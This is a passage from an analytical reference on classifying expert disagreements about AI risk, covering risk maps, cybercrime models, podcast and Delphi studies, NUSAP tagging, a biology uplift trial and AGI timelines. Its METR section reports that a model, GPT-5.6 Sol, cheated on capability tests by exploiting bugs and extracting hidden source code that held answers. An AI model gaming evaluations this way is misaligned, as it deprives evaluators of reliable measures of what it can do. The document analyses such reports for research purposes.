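The engineer and the economist could also try to combine their diagrams. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) attempted this for the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk. It built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, which showed some of the main disagreements as connected boxes. The larger map covers routes to very capable AI, how sudden progress might be, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control of AI.

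An arrow in the map means that learning about one box should change the estimate in another, even if neither causes the other. For example, learning about human evolution may change someone's estimate of how fast AI will improve, but it won't make AI improve faster. Locations in the map are therefore places in people's reasoning, so a doubt about an analogy can have a location. The Walker matrix has no obvious row for such a doubt, because Walker and colleagues expect a model to represent causes and effects.

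The project also represented one kind of doubt that Carlsmith's chain couldn't express. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project's software demonstration used the chain as the "inside view". Its diagram put this beside "outside-view" estimates, based on more general considerations, and included a way to weight the two. But the map ends with ways of losing control, so it can help people locate a disagreement about how likely those are. It is much less help if they disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

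Building such maps by hand is slow. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where each box's probability depends on the boxes with arrows pointing to it. Meyer reports that this cut weeks of work to minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. If it works, every expert could have a diagram, but somebody would still have to decide whether boxes from different essays mean the same thing.

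### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

More recent work has narrower subjects and much more detail. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

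The chance of success is broken down further into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems.

For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and gave new ones. A language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The researchers combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's estimates, so the spread of the results includes the experts' disagreements about the numbers.

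Murray and colleagues then used Borgonovo indices to calculate how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty, and found that no single factor dominated. A factor's index measures how much, on average, learning that factor's value changes the distribution of the total.

The location problem does not arise here because everyone supplies numbers for the same model. The researchers hope that publishing the numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", and it probably will for disagreements about those numbers. When they compared human experts with simulated ones on the ransomware model, the two groups' probabilities were close, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Two factors that are each 70% lower would reduce the total to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of its original value, which helps to explain why the two groups' estimates of the total increase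 in risk could differ more than tenfold.

For the other eight models, the spread mostly reflects differences among five simulated experts, all generated by one language model. The simulated experts varied less than the human ones on the ransomware model, so a narrow range in those eight is weak evidence that human experts would agree.

The models also leave out attacks of a completely new kind, safeguards that might stop criminals from using the AI, and defenders' reactions to AI-assisted attacks. An expert who thinks defenders will use AI to repair weaknesses faster than attackers can find them can only lower the chance of success, which a reader may mistake for a low opinion of the attackers. Murray and colleagues say that later versions could include defenders and safeguards. Until then, the indices divide the uncertainty among the factors in the formula and assign none to the possibility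 that a factor is missing.

Touzet and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the cybercrime models, explain how such models might fit into regulation. They want analysts to set out each path from hazard to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of its steps. They say published estimates tend to overlook how the steps depend on each other. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when the failures are independent, but 10% of the time when the same flaw defeats both.

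They leave the choice of how much risk to tolerate to policymakers, which keeps this dispute over values visible and outside the model. They suggest one arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. A regulator might then receive figures from models with different structures, and the range given with each figure would not show how far the developers disagreed.

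### Why the spread inside one model is too narrow

For example, suppose the engineer and the economist agree that there were 100 incidents this year, with a standard error of 10, and that the number of companies using the systems will double every year. They want to predict the number of incidents three years from now.

In the engineer's model, people keep missing the same share of harmful actions, so incidents double every year too. The forecast is 100 × 2³, or 800, with a standard deviation of 80. In the economist's model, stricter rules halve the number of incidents per company each year, which cancels the growth. The forecast is 100, with a standard deviation of 10.

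Each expert could report an error of only 10%, and neither range comes anywhere near the other. If a regulator gives the two models equal weight, the average forecast is 450, and the variance is:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their forecasts

= (80² + 10²) / 2 + 350²

= 3,250 + 122,500

= 125,750

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or about 355. Disagreement between the models accounts for 97% of the variance. Counting this year's incidents twice as accurately would reduce the standard deviation only to about 351.

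A wider range for the 10% would have covered the economist's answer if it allowed for people missing as few as 1.25% of harmful actions. The engineer would have little reason to consider so low a figure without already taking the economist's ring seriously, so varying the numbers in a model tests its structure only by accident.

The same limit applies to Carlsmith's sensitivity test. Low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, a wide range, but all of them were calculated from the same chain of premises.

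The combined figure of 355 has weaknesses too. It depends on the weights, and would be about 223 if the regulator gave the engineer's model a weight of 90%. It also assumes that one of the two models is right, when both may be wrong. Nobody expects 450 incidents, so the regulator would learn more from seeing both forecasts.

Matching forecasts can also hide differences between models. Both models forecast 100 for this year, so the variance between their forecasts is zero, even though the experts already disagree about what the rules will do.

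### Substitutes for a location in a model

Experts who share no model can still locate their disagreement in the steps of an argument, as Carlsmith's premises show. They can say which step they reject without agreeing on how the world works. But they have to discuss the same argument, and none of its steps will match the worry of someone who fears AI for a different reason.

A shared list of questions requires even less agreement. The engineer and the economist could start with how many companies will use the systems in three years, and find that they agree. They could then ask how many incidents there will be per company. The engineer expects the same number as today, and the economist expects an eighth of that. Finally, they could ask the same question assuming no government changes its rules, and both would expect today's number. They would then have traced their disagreement to the effect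 of rule changes without either having to accept the other's diagram.

The result depends heavily on who writes the list. An engineer working alone might not have thought to ask about rules. Some people will also reject the questions themselves, as oliviahelens did when she argued that employment figures miss what matters about AI.

Each expert could instead fill in a separate matrix, with notes on which entries correspond. This preserves both points of view and shows what one expert includes and the other leaves out. Competition between developers, for example, would stand out because it has no counterpart in the engineer's matrix. Comparing every pair of matrices takes one comparison for two experts but 36 for nine. Analysts may also classify the same doubt differently, so someone has to ask about each mismatch before treating it as a disagreement.

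Risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk, offers a substitute that doesn't use locations. An assessor gives a probability and rates the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI, with criteria that Flage and Aven proposed in 2009. The assessor can also give a range of probabilities. For example, a 25% to 50% chance that a system produces false information means that this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

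The practice would be new to much of the field. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

A strength-of-knowledge statement can show a difference between experts who give the same probability. If two experts both put the chance of a serious incident at 10%, but one rates the supporting knowledge as strong and the other as weak, they will probably react differently to new evidence. Wilson and colleagues stress that a "weak" rating, like a low pedigree score, isn't a criticism of the assessor.

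Strength-of-knowledge statements also share the main weakness of pedigree scores. They do little to help find the cause of a dispute. The engineer and the economist could both honestly rate their knowledge as "weak" and still need something like the list of questions to discover that they disagree about the rules.

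## Studies that sort disagreements about AI risk

The engineer and the economist found the source of their disagreement by answering the same questions in turn. Most people who argue about AI risk never do this, so researchers have tried to sort their disagreements using interviews, forecasts and surveys.

### Premises from podcast interviews

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models in *Why They Disagree* to sort the reasons that guests gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them about AI. Their transcripts cover 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They released the first version of the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

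Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised what a guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. Every premise got one of five tags, which correspond roughly to the four kinds of disagreement. The examples here are invented:

| Tag | Example | Kind of disagreement |
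|---|---|---|
| Factual | Chatbots have already given people dangerous advice | Data |
| Forecast | Most hospitals will use AI for diagnosis by 2035 | Data or model |
| Causal | Competition leaves companies less time for testing | Model |
| Definitional | A program that can't act on its own isn't an agent | Definitional |
| Evaluative | Losing privacy is worse than losing convenience | Value |

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, usually with four to seven premises each. People rarely spell out a whole argument, so for 76% of the conclusions the models also added premises that the guest seemed to take for granted. Guests stated about 95% of the forecasts, but the models supplied 42.5% of the evaluative premises and 39.7% of the definitional ones.

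### From opposing conclusions to "root" divergences

The researchers then compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met. For existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions make 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without the 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person.

For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they classified the pair as in conflict, which they did for 7,526 (82%) of the existential-risk pairs. The models then identified incompatible claims in the two arguments, which Koçak and colleagues call divergences, and separated the "roots" from the rest. For example, two guests might disagree about whether safety rules will keep up with AI only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Settling the question of speed would end the disagreement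 about rules, so only the disagreement about speed is a root.

They compared the roots with a base rate, meaning how often each type of premise appears in the two arguments. If forecasts make up 10% of the premises but 25% of the roots, people disagree about forecasts more than they would if every premise were equally likely to cause trouble. The table gives the average share of roots in each debate, with the base rate in brackets:

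| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in conflict | 7,526 of 9,182 | 869 of 2,358 | 265 of 1,030 |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | under 1% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

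In the debate about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the roots of disagreement, well above their base rates. Values and definitions are not above their base rates. In the debate about relationships, which includes AI companions, values and definitions together make up 40% of the roots, compared with 15% for existential risk.

The result for relationships is uncertain because it rests on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The 95% interval for the excess of evaluative roots runs from 9 percentage points below the base rate to 17 above, and the interval for definitional roots from 1 below to 17 above. Guests clearly talked more about values when the subject was companionship, but the study can't show that values made up a larger share of their disagreements than of their talk. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that neither excess is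 statistically significant but still call this debate "different in kind".

Forecasts are also hard to interpret. Someone who predicts that AI will improve gradually probably has a model behind the prediction, even if they don't explain it on a podcast. Some forecast roots may therefore be model disagreements that look like forecasts only because a guest stopped giving reasons.

The low share of value roots for existential risk depends heavily on the last step of the method, in which the models separated out the roots. Before that step, evaluative divergences made up 16.1% of the total, almost exactly their base rate. Their share fell to 11.1% because the models judged that many of the value disputes would disappear if the speakers settled something else. That judgment may be correct, but it is a guess about what people would do after changing their minds.

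Koçak and colleagues also grouped each side's causal arguments. For existential risk, they listed 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was that a very capable AI would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. The most common optimistic one was that nobody can see a credible near-term path to superintelligence. The researchers then matched the two sides' arguments by hand under shared questions, such as how quickly a decisive capability could emerge. Like the list of questions that helped the engineer and the economist, the result depends heavily on who writes it.

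### What the human reviewers checked

Two doctoral students tested the first part of the method. They extracted conclusions and premises from 30 randomly chosen summaries, then looked at what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 arguments, and said they had found arguments the models had missed. They repeated the exercise with new output in June 2026, when both accepted 196 of 200 arguments (98%) without reservation and neither found any invented content.

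The 98% is a rate of approval, so it can't be compared with a kappa, because approving a reasonable answer is easier than arriving at the same answer independently. For example, one student had recorded a worry about inequality as a separate conclusion, while the models had made it a premise of another conclusion. The student accepted this as a difference that two people might also have. The students also worked from summaries, so they wouldn't have noticed if a summary left out something important from the interview.

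More seriously, the students didn't check the divergences or their types, on which the main results depend. The only test of those is whether the models agreed with each other:

| Share of cases | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed on whether a pair was in conflict | 86.4% | 75.7% | 73.1% |
| Both first-stage models found the same divergence | 74.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
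| They also traced it to exactly the same premises | 59.9% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| They gave a shared divergence the same type | 84.6% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Both matched the final decision on whether it was a root | 72.5% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

The two models agreed fairly well on types. For existential risk, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8, assuming that both used the five types as often as they appear in the final results. But language models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Both might tag "AI will take away meaningful work" as a forecast when the speaker meant that work ought to be meaningful. Several people could check the models' tags by tagging a few hundred divergences without seeing the models' answers.

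### Repeated arguments and unspoken values

The 7,526 conflicting pairs are not independent, because one pessimist's odd argument can appear in as many as 87 of them. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 10.6 to 12.4 percentage points for the excess of causal roots in the existential-risk debate. Koçak and colleagues instead resampled whole conclusions, which widens the interval to between 6.4 and 16.9 points. The whole interval is still above zero, but it may be too narrow because one guest can supply several conclusions.

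The pairs also mix opinions from different years. In the paper's example about jobs, the investor Ray Dalio speaks in episode 54 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in episode 367. Some guests may appear to disagree only because one spoke before the other's evidence existed.

The results describe how a group of prominent people argue with one interviewer on one podcast, where, as Koçak and colleagues note, conversations tend to focus on scientific and technological arguments. People discussing the same risks to jobs at a union meeting might disagree about values far more often.

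People may also leave their values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recover unstated values, but the models can recover only those an argument needs to make sense. If two guests discuss extinction, a model can reasonably add "extinction is bad" to both arguments, and the guests then appear to share their values. It can't infer that one guest would accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for curing most diseases and the other wouldn't. The method is therefore better at finding what people value than how much they value it, and disputes about risk are often about the latter.

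It may also miss differences in framing. In the debate about relationships, about three quarters of the pairs dropped out at the start because one person could have held both conclusions. Koçak and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sides are making claims about different things. That is close to what this field calls ambiguity, but those pairs are not counted among the definitional roots. In a few other pairs, the models found a conflict between the conclusions but none between the premises. In one of these, the economist Paul Krugman and the AI researcher Andrew Ng were answering different questions: Krugman argued that automation today is no different in kind from earlier automation, and Ng argued that talk of superhuman AI distracts people from job losses.

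The five tags also don't cover disputes about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues put such disputes under values, but suggest that they may need a category of their own. A pedigree matrix would suit these disputes better, because its users rate the evidence separately from the claim.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

Koçak and colleagues' other reply is that researchers who brought opponents together reached the same conclusion. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament that revealed large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. The institute reports that it followed up in April and May 2023 with a project on what drives the disagreement about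 AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports 22 participants, a mixture of experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century.

Koçak and colleagues report that the participants' views hardly converged. They attribute the disagreements to causal models, forecasts and different ideas of intelligence and control, not to moral conflict. Participants in such a project can question each other, so they are more likely than a language model to uncover an unstated value.

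Still, the project centred on forecasts, and a forecast doesn't record how much risk someone would tolerate. Two people who both forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe may disagree about whether that risk is worth taking. A group that meets to explain why its probabilities differ will mostly find disagreements that affect probabilities. The project gives some support to the podcast study, but both methods may undercount disagreements about values for a similar reason.

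How much people disagree also depends on the period they are asked about. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. Part of the dispute may therefore be about how soon a catastrophe would happen. For example, if one person expects people to lose control of AI around 2080 and another expects it around 2180, they will disagree about the risk this century but agree about the risk over the next 1,000 years.

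The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". Saeri and colleagues were more hopeful in June 2026, suggesting that the method might resolve disagreements that their own survey couldn't. The 2023 project suggests that adversarial collaboration is better at locating disagreements than at resolving them.

### Vulnerability and responsibility in the Delphi study

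Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts was a three-round Delphi study, in which people give ratings and reasons, read the others' anonymous answers, and can then change their ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. They judged how bad each risk was, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to it, from AI developers to the general public, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

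Saeri and colleagues call disagreement about vulnerability "largely empirical", because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They call disagreement about responsibility "largely normative", because it depends on how people weigh direct against indirect causes and where they think legal liability should fall. They reached both labels by reasoning about the questions. They published many of the experts' written reasons but don't describe sorting those reasons by kind to check the labels.

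The label for responsibility fits only partly. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal influence on the harm. Only obligation is mainly a matter of values. One expert could not see how to hold companies that supply computing power and data responsible for anything without giving up privacy. Another thought these companies were highly responsible because they control which models and checking tools their customers can get, and at what price. The second expert was making a claim about how the industry works, so evidence might change the rating. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference.

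Some disagreement about vulnerability may come from definitions. One expert complained that the list of actors left out people refused a loan because of a bank's AI system. The list did include "affected stakeholders", which covers such people. An expert who overlooked that category might have counted them as users and so rated users as more vulnerable, and more evidence about loans wouldn't remove that difference.

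Some such misunderstandings remained in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, even though participants could correct their reading of a question between rounds. When the survey asked who was responsible for the welfare of AI systems, some experts thought about harm to the systems and others about harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts.

The experts agreed most when their ratings were extreme. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference follows from the definition of consensus, which required most experts to choose the median rating itself. When the median is the top of the scale, at least half of them must have chosen it. A label for the disagreement would be most useful for the middle ratings, and it would have to come from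 the experts' written reasons. The study's data are public, so other researchers could have several people tag those reasons and report how often the taggers agree.

### International AI assessments

Governments are more likely to read an official assessment than a study of podcasts, and the best known is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the report's first edition as a synthesis of evidence by 96 experts. That edition could record where scientists already agreed, but it wasn't a process for reaching agreement. Its writers could use work that hadn't been peer reviewed, and they chose sources partly for their originality, impact and openness about methods. Those criteria overlap with the ones in a pedigree matrix, but the report uses them to select sources and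 doesn't show readers a score for each claim.

Saeri and colleagues cite the 2025 and 2026 editions as catalogues of threats, ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. Such a catalogue sorts risks by the harm they might do. It could also sort the uncertainties by kind, but neither description shows whether the 2026 edition does.

It is even less clear how the United Nations' scientific panel on AI will report disagreement. Bommasani wrote most of his paper before the UN created the panel, and he added in a footnote that its exact function was still unclear. He also thought that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardized its role.

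Bommasani recommends learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. If they can't, they use standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and they may describe rival interpretations or attach comments from those who dissent. A minister can learn from the standard terms how likely something is, but not why the authors disagree. A dissenting comment can explain the disagreement if its author says whether the objection is to the data, the model or something else.

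### Uses of NUSAP and the Walker matrix on AI risk

A brief search of preprints found no study that applies NUSAP or the Walker matrix to AI risk, though a longer search might find one. The closest match was *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), which applies the Walker locations to cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure controlled by software) and adds others, such as decision making. It also changes the definition of a location slightly. Walker and colleagues define it as a place in the analyst's model, while the 2025 paper defines it as a place in the system where someone observes uncertainty. The newer definition is easier to apply to a machine with known parts than to a dispute about what future AI will do.

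Some work on AI risk uses only parts of the typologies. Touzet and colleagues call the uncertainty about advanced AI largely epistemic and attribute it to a lack of historical data, gaps in risk analysis and unequal access to information. They expect the uncertainty to last under current methods of building AI, partly because researchers still have limited ways to understand how models work inside. The label is reasonable, but these causes need different remedies. A law could reduce unequal access by making companies share what they know, but it couldn't supply the missing historical data.

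Murray and colleagues also describe the spread in their cybercrime estimates as epistemic. The estimates are of average yearly losses, so the spread shows how unsure the experts were about the average but leaves out how much losses vary from year to year. An insurer deciding how much money to keep in reserve would need to know both.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites a paper on six levels of treating uncertainty in risk analysis, but the citation alone doesn't show that anyone has applied the levels to AI.

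*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) comes closest to stating the need for something like NUSAP. It acknowledges that AI risk assessments still depend on the assessor's subjective judgment, which makes it hard for decision makers to tell how reliable a prediction is. It proposes better ways to quantify uncertainty and a shared collection of documented paths from hazard to harm. Adding a pedigree score to each step of a path would take fairly little work.

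## Four AI disputes classified step by step

Hardly anyone seems to have applied NUSAP or the Walker matrix to AI risk, so the best way to learn what they contribute is to try them on real disputes. This section classifies four, chosen because people have published their positions on them, in most cases with numbers.

### A procedure for tagging a dispute

The procedure is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it. The analyst takes two opposed claims and imagines removing one source of difference at a time:

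1. **Definitions.** Restate both claims without the disputed words, so that they concern the same event or quantity.
2. **Data.** Suppose both people accept the same observations.
3. **Model.** Suppose they also accept the same account of what causes what.
4. **Remainder.** If they still disagree, find out why. They disagree about values if they expect the same outcomes but rank them differently. They have different frames if they are asking different questions. They disagree about expected conduct if the gap closes once the analyst stipulates what some company or government will do.

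Whenever the gap shrinks, the analyst records a tag for that step and a reason. Most disputes earn several tags.

Definitions come first because people can't usefully compare observations until they are counting the same thing. The order of the other steps is partly a choice, and it can change the result.

### How the order changes the answer

Suppose expert A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system and a 0.5 chance that people then fail to stop it. A's estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Expert B's figures are 0.2 and 0.1, which give 0.02. The two estimates differ by 0.38.

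Replacing A's figures with B's one at a time shows how much each factor contributes to the gap. Changing the first factor gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which removes 0.30 of the gap, and changing the second then removes the remaining 0.08. In the opposite order, changing the second factor gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and removes 0.32, leaving 0.06 for the first.

| | Removed by the first factor | Removed by the second factor |
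|---|---|---|
| First factor changed first | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Second factor changed first | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Average of both orders | 0.18 | 0.20 |

If the experts disagree about the first factor because of data and about the second because of their models, one analyst could attribute 79% of the gap to data and another could attribute 84% of it to models, without either making an arithmetic error.

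Averaging over every possible order treats the factors equally, and game theorists call the result the Shapley value. The number of orders grows quickly, from two with two factors to 120 with five. When the estimate is a simple product, comparing ratios is easier, because A's first factor is four times B's and A's second is five times B's whatever the order. This doesn't work if the experts add some of their numbers instead of multiplying them.

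Most disputes have no such numbers to average, but the analyst can still repeat the steps in a different order and mark any tag that appears in only one of the two attempts.

### Do language models help novices in a biology laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

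The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But when the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a sceptic cites the first result to show that language models don't help, and a worried reader cites the second to show that they do.

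The two readers may mean different things by "help", so the dispute gets a definitional tag. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but it didn't finish the core tasks more often. If both readers agree that "help" means finishing the core tasks, the worried reader can no longer rely on the intermediate steps. They could still disagree, because the pooled estimate for finishing the core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes both a drop in success and a doubling.

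The interval is wide because so few people finished. If two more people with language models had completed the core tasks, their group would have had the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish. If the true rate is 6.6%, the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a required sample of about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is roughly four times as many as took part, so the dispute also gets a data tag.

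Even if a larger trial with the same models found an effect of exactly 1.4, the two readers could still disagree about what later models would do. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. Someone who thinks hands-on skill is the main obstacle would expect a better language model to make little difference. But the models made frequent mistakes in one core task, and someone who thinks those mistakes were the main obstacle would expect a better model to help much more. This is a model disagreement, and it has become more important since the trial because the models in use have changed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

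Two people who expect the same effect might also disagree about whether society should tolerate it. The two readers have said nothing that shows such a disagreement, so the analyst should ask them before adding a value tag.

A second analyst could reasonably replace the definitional tag with a framing tag, because two officials may be asking different questions. One may want to know how many novices can finish in eight weeks, and the other how many would get close enough to finish with more time. Each would still want an answer to their own question if the meaning of "help" changed.

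### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

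The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
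| Not at all, discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same attempts can support all three. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 4 out of 6, or 67%, if the analyst discards the cheating. Twelve hours is too long for the model to succeed half the time under the first rule, but not under the other two.

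#### The NUSAP entry

With METR's standard rule, the figure might look like this in NUSAP:

11 : hours of skilled human work at 50% success, cheating counted as failure, June 2026 : 5 to 40 : Low : (2, 3, 2, 1)

The numeral is 11 because a decimal place would be pointless with so wide a spread. The assessment is "Low" because METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The pedigree uses the four criteria from the matrix for emission data:

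| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2 | Success at test tasks should go with success at real software work, but real work is often less well defined |
| Empirical basis | 3 | METR observed the model directly, but cheating left few clean results on the long tasks |
| Method | 2 | The method is a leading one in a young field, but here the result depends heavily on one scoring rule |
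| Validation | 1 | METR could compare the result only with the long-term trend and with other test scores, which OpenAI supplied |

The scores add up to 8 out of 16, a strength of 0.5. A second analyst might lower the proxy score to 1 because the tasks seem only weakly related to real work, and raise the method score to 3 because METR applied its usual method correctly. The total would still be 8, so the two analysts would appear to agree if they reported only the strength.

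The unit is the most useful part of the entry because it includes the scoring rule. The spread of 5 to 40 hours covers a factor of eight, but changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Writing only "hours" as the unit would hide this larger uncertainty. With the rule included, readers can see that an entry of 11 and one of 270 measure different things. The figure of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also a long extrapolation, since METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

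NUSAP has no obvious place to record the terms on which METR did the work. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. An analyst could mention the approval requirement in the assessment, but none of the four pedigree scores would reflect it.

#### The tags

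If one person quotes 11 and another quotes 270, their disagreement counts as definitional, because both figures describe the same attempts and most of the disagreement disappears once they adopt the same scoring rule.

They may still disagree about what the model could have done without cheating. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed, which may be wrong. Testers could check this by fixing the bugs and running the tasks again, so the dispute also gets a data tag.

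The third tag is framing. A company that wants to use the model for its programming cares about honest success, while a security team may want to know what the model can achieve by any means, so each has a good reason to choose a different rule. A second analyst could drop the definitional tag and treat the whole dispute as one of framing. Another could call a test with exploitable bugs a faulty instrument and tag only the data.

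The exact figure mattered little to METR's own decision. METR relied on the trend and the other test scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. Two people could accept that conclusion and still disagree about the time horizon by a factor of 24.

### When will advanced AI arrive?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

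The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts much earlier dates. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in the group's first update of the year, Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's to mid-2030. The group's forecasts have since moved slightly earlier.

#### Two different events

The two groups are forecasting different things. AI Futures' dates are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could expect the first in 2029 and the second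 in 2050 without contradiction.

A fairer comparison would use a later AI Futures milestone, the "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" described in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). This AI can automate nearly all white-collar work, so it is much closer to the survey's AGI.

The 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two medians gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, that it arrives by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the survey's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057. This is an approximation, since the two medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the gap is wider than the headline dates imply.

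#### The same measurements, different implications

The two sides may not disagree much about what current systems can do. The survey asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. So a forecaster can expect rapid progress in coding and still expect AGI to take decades.

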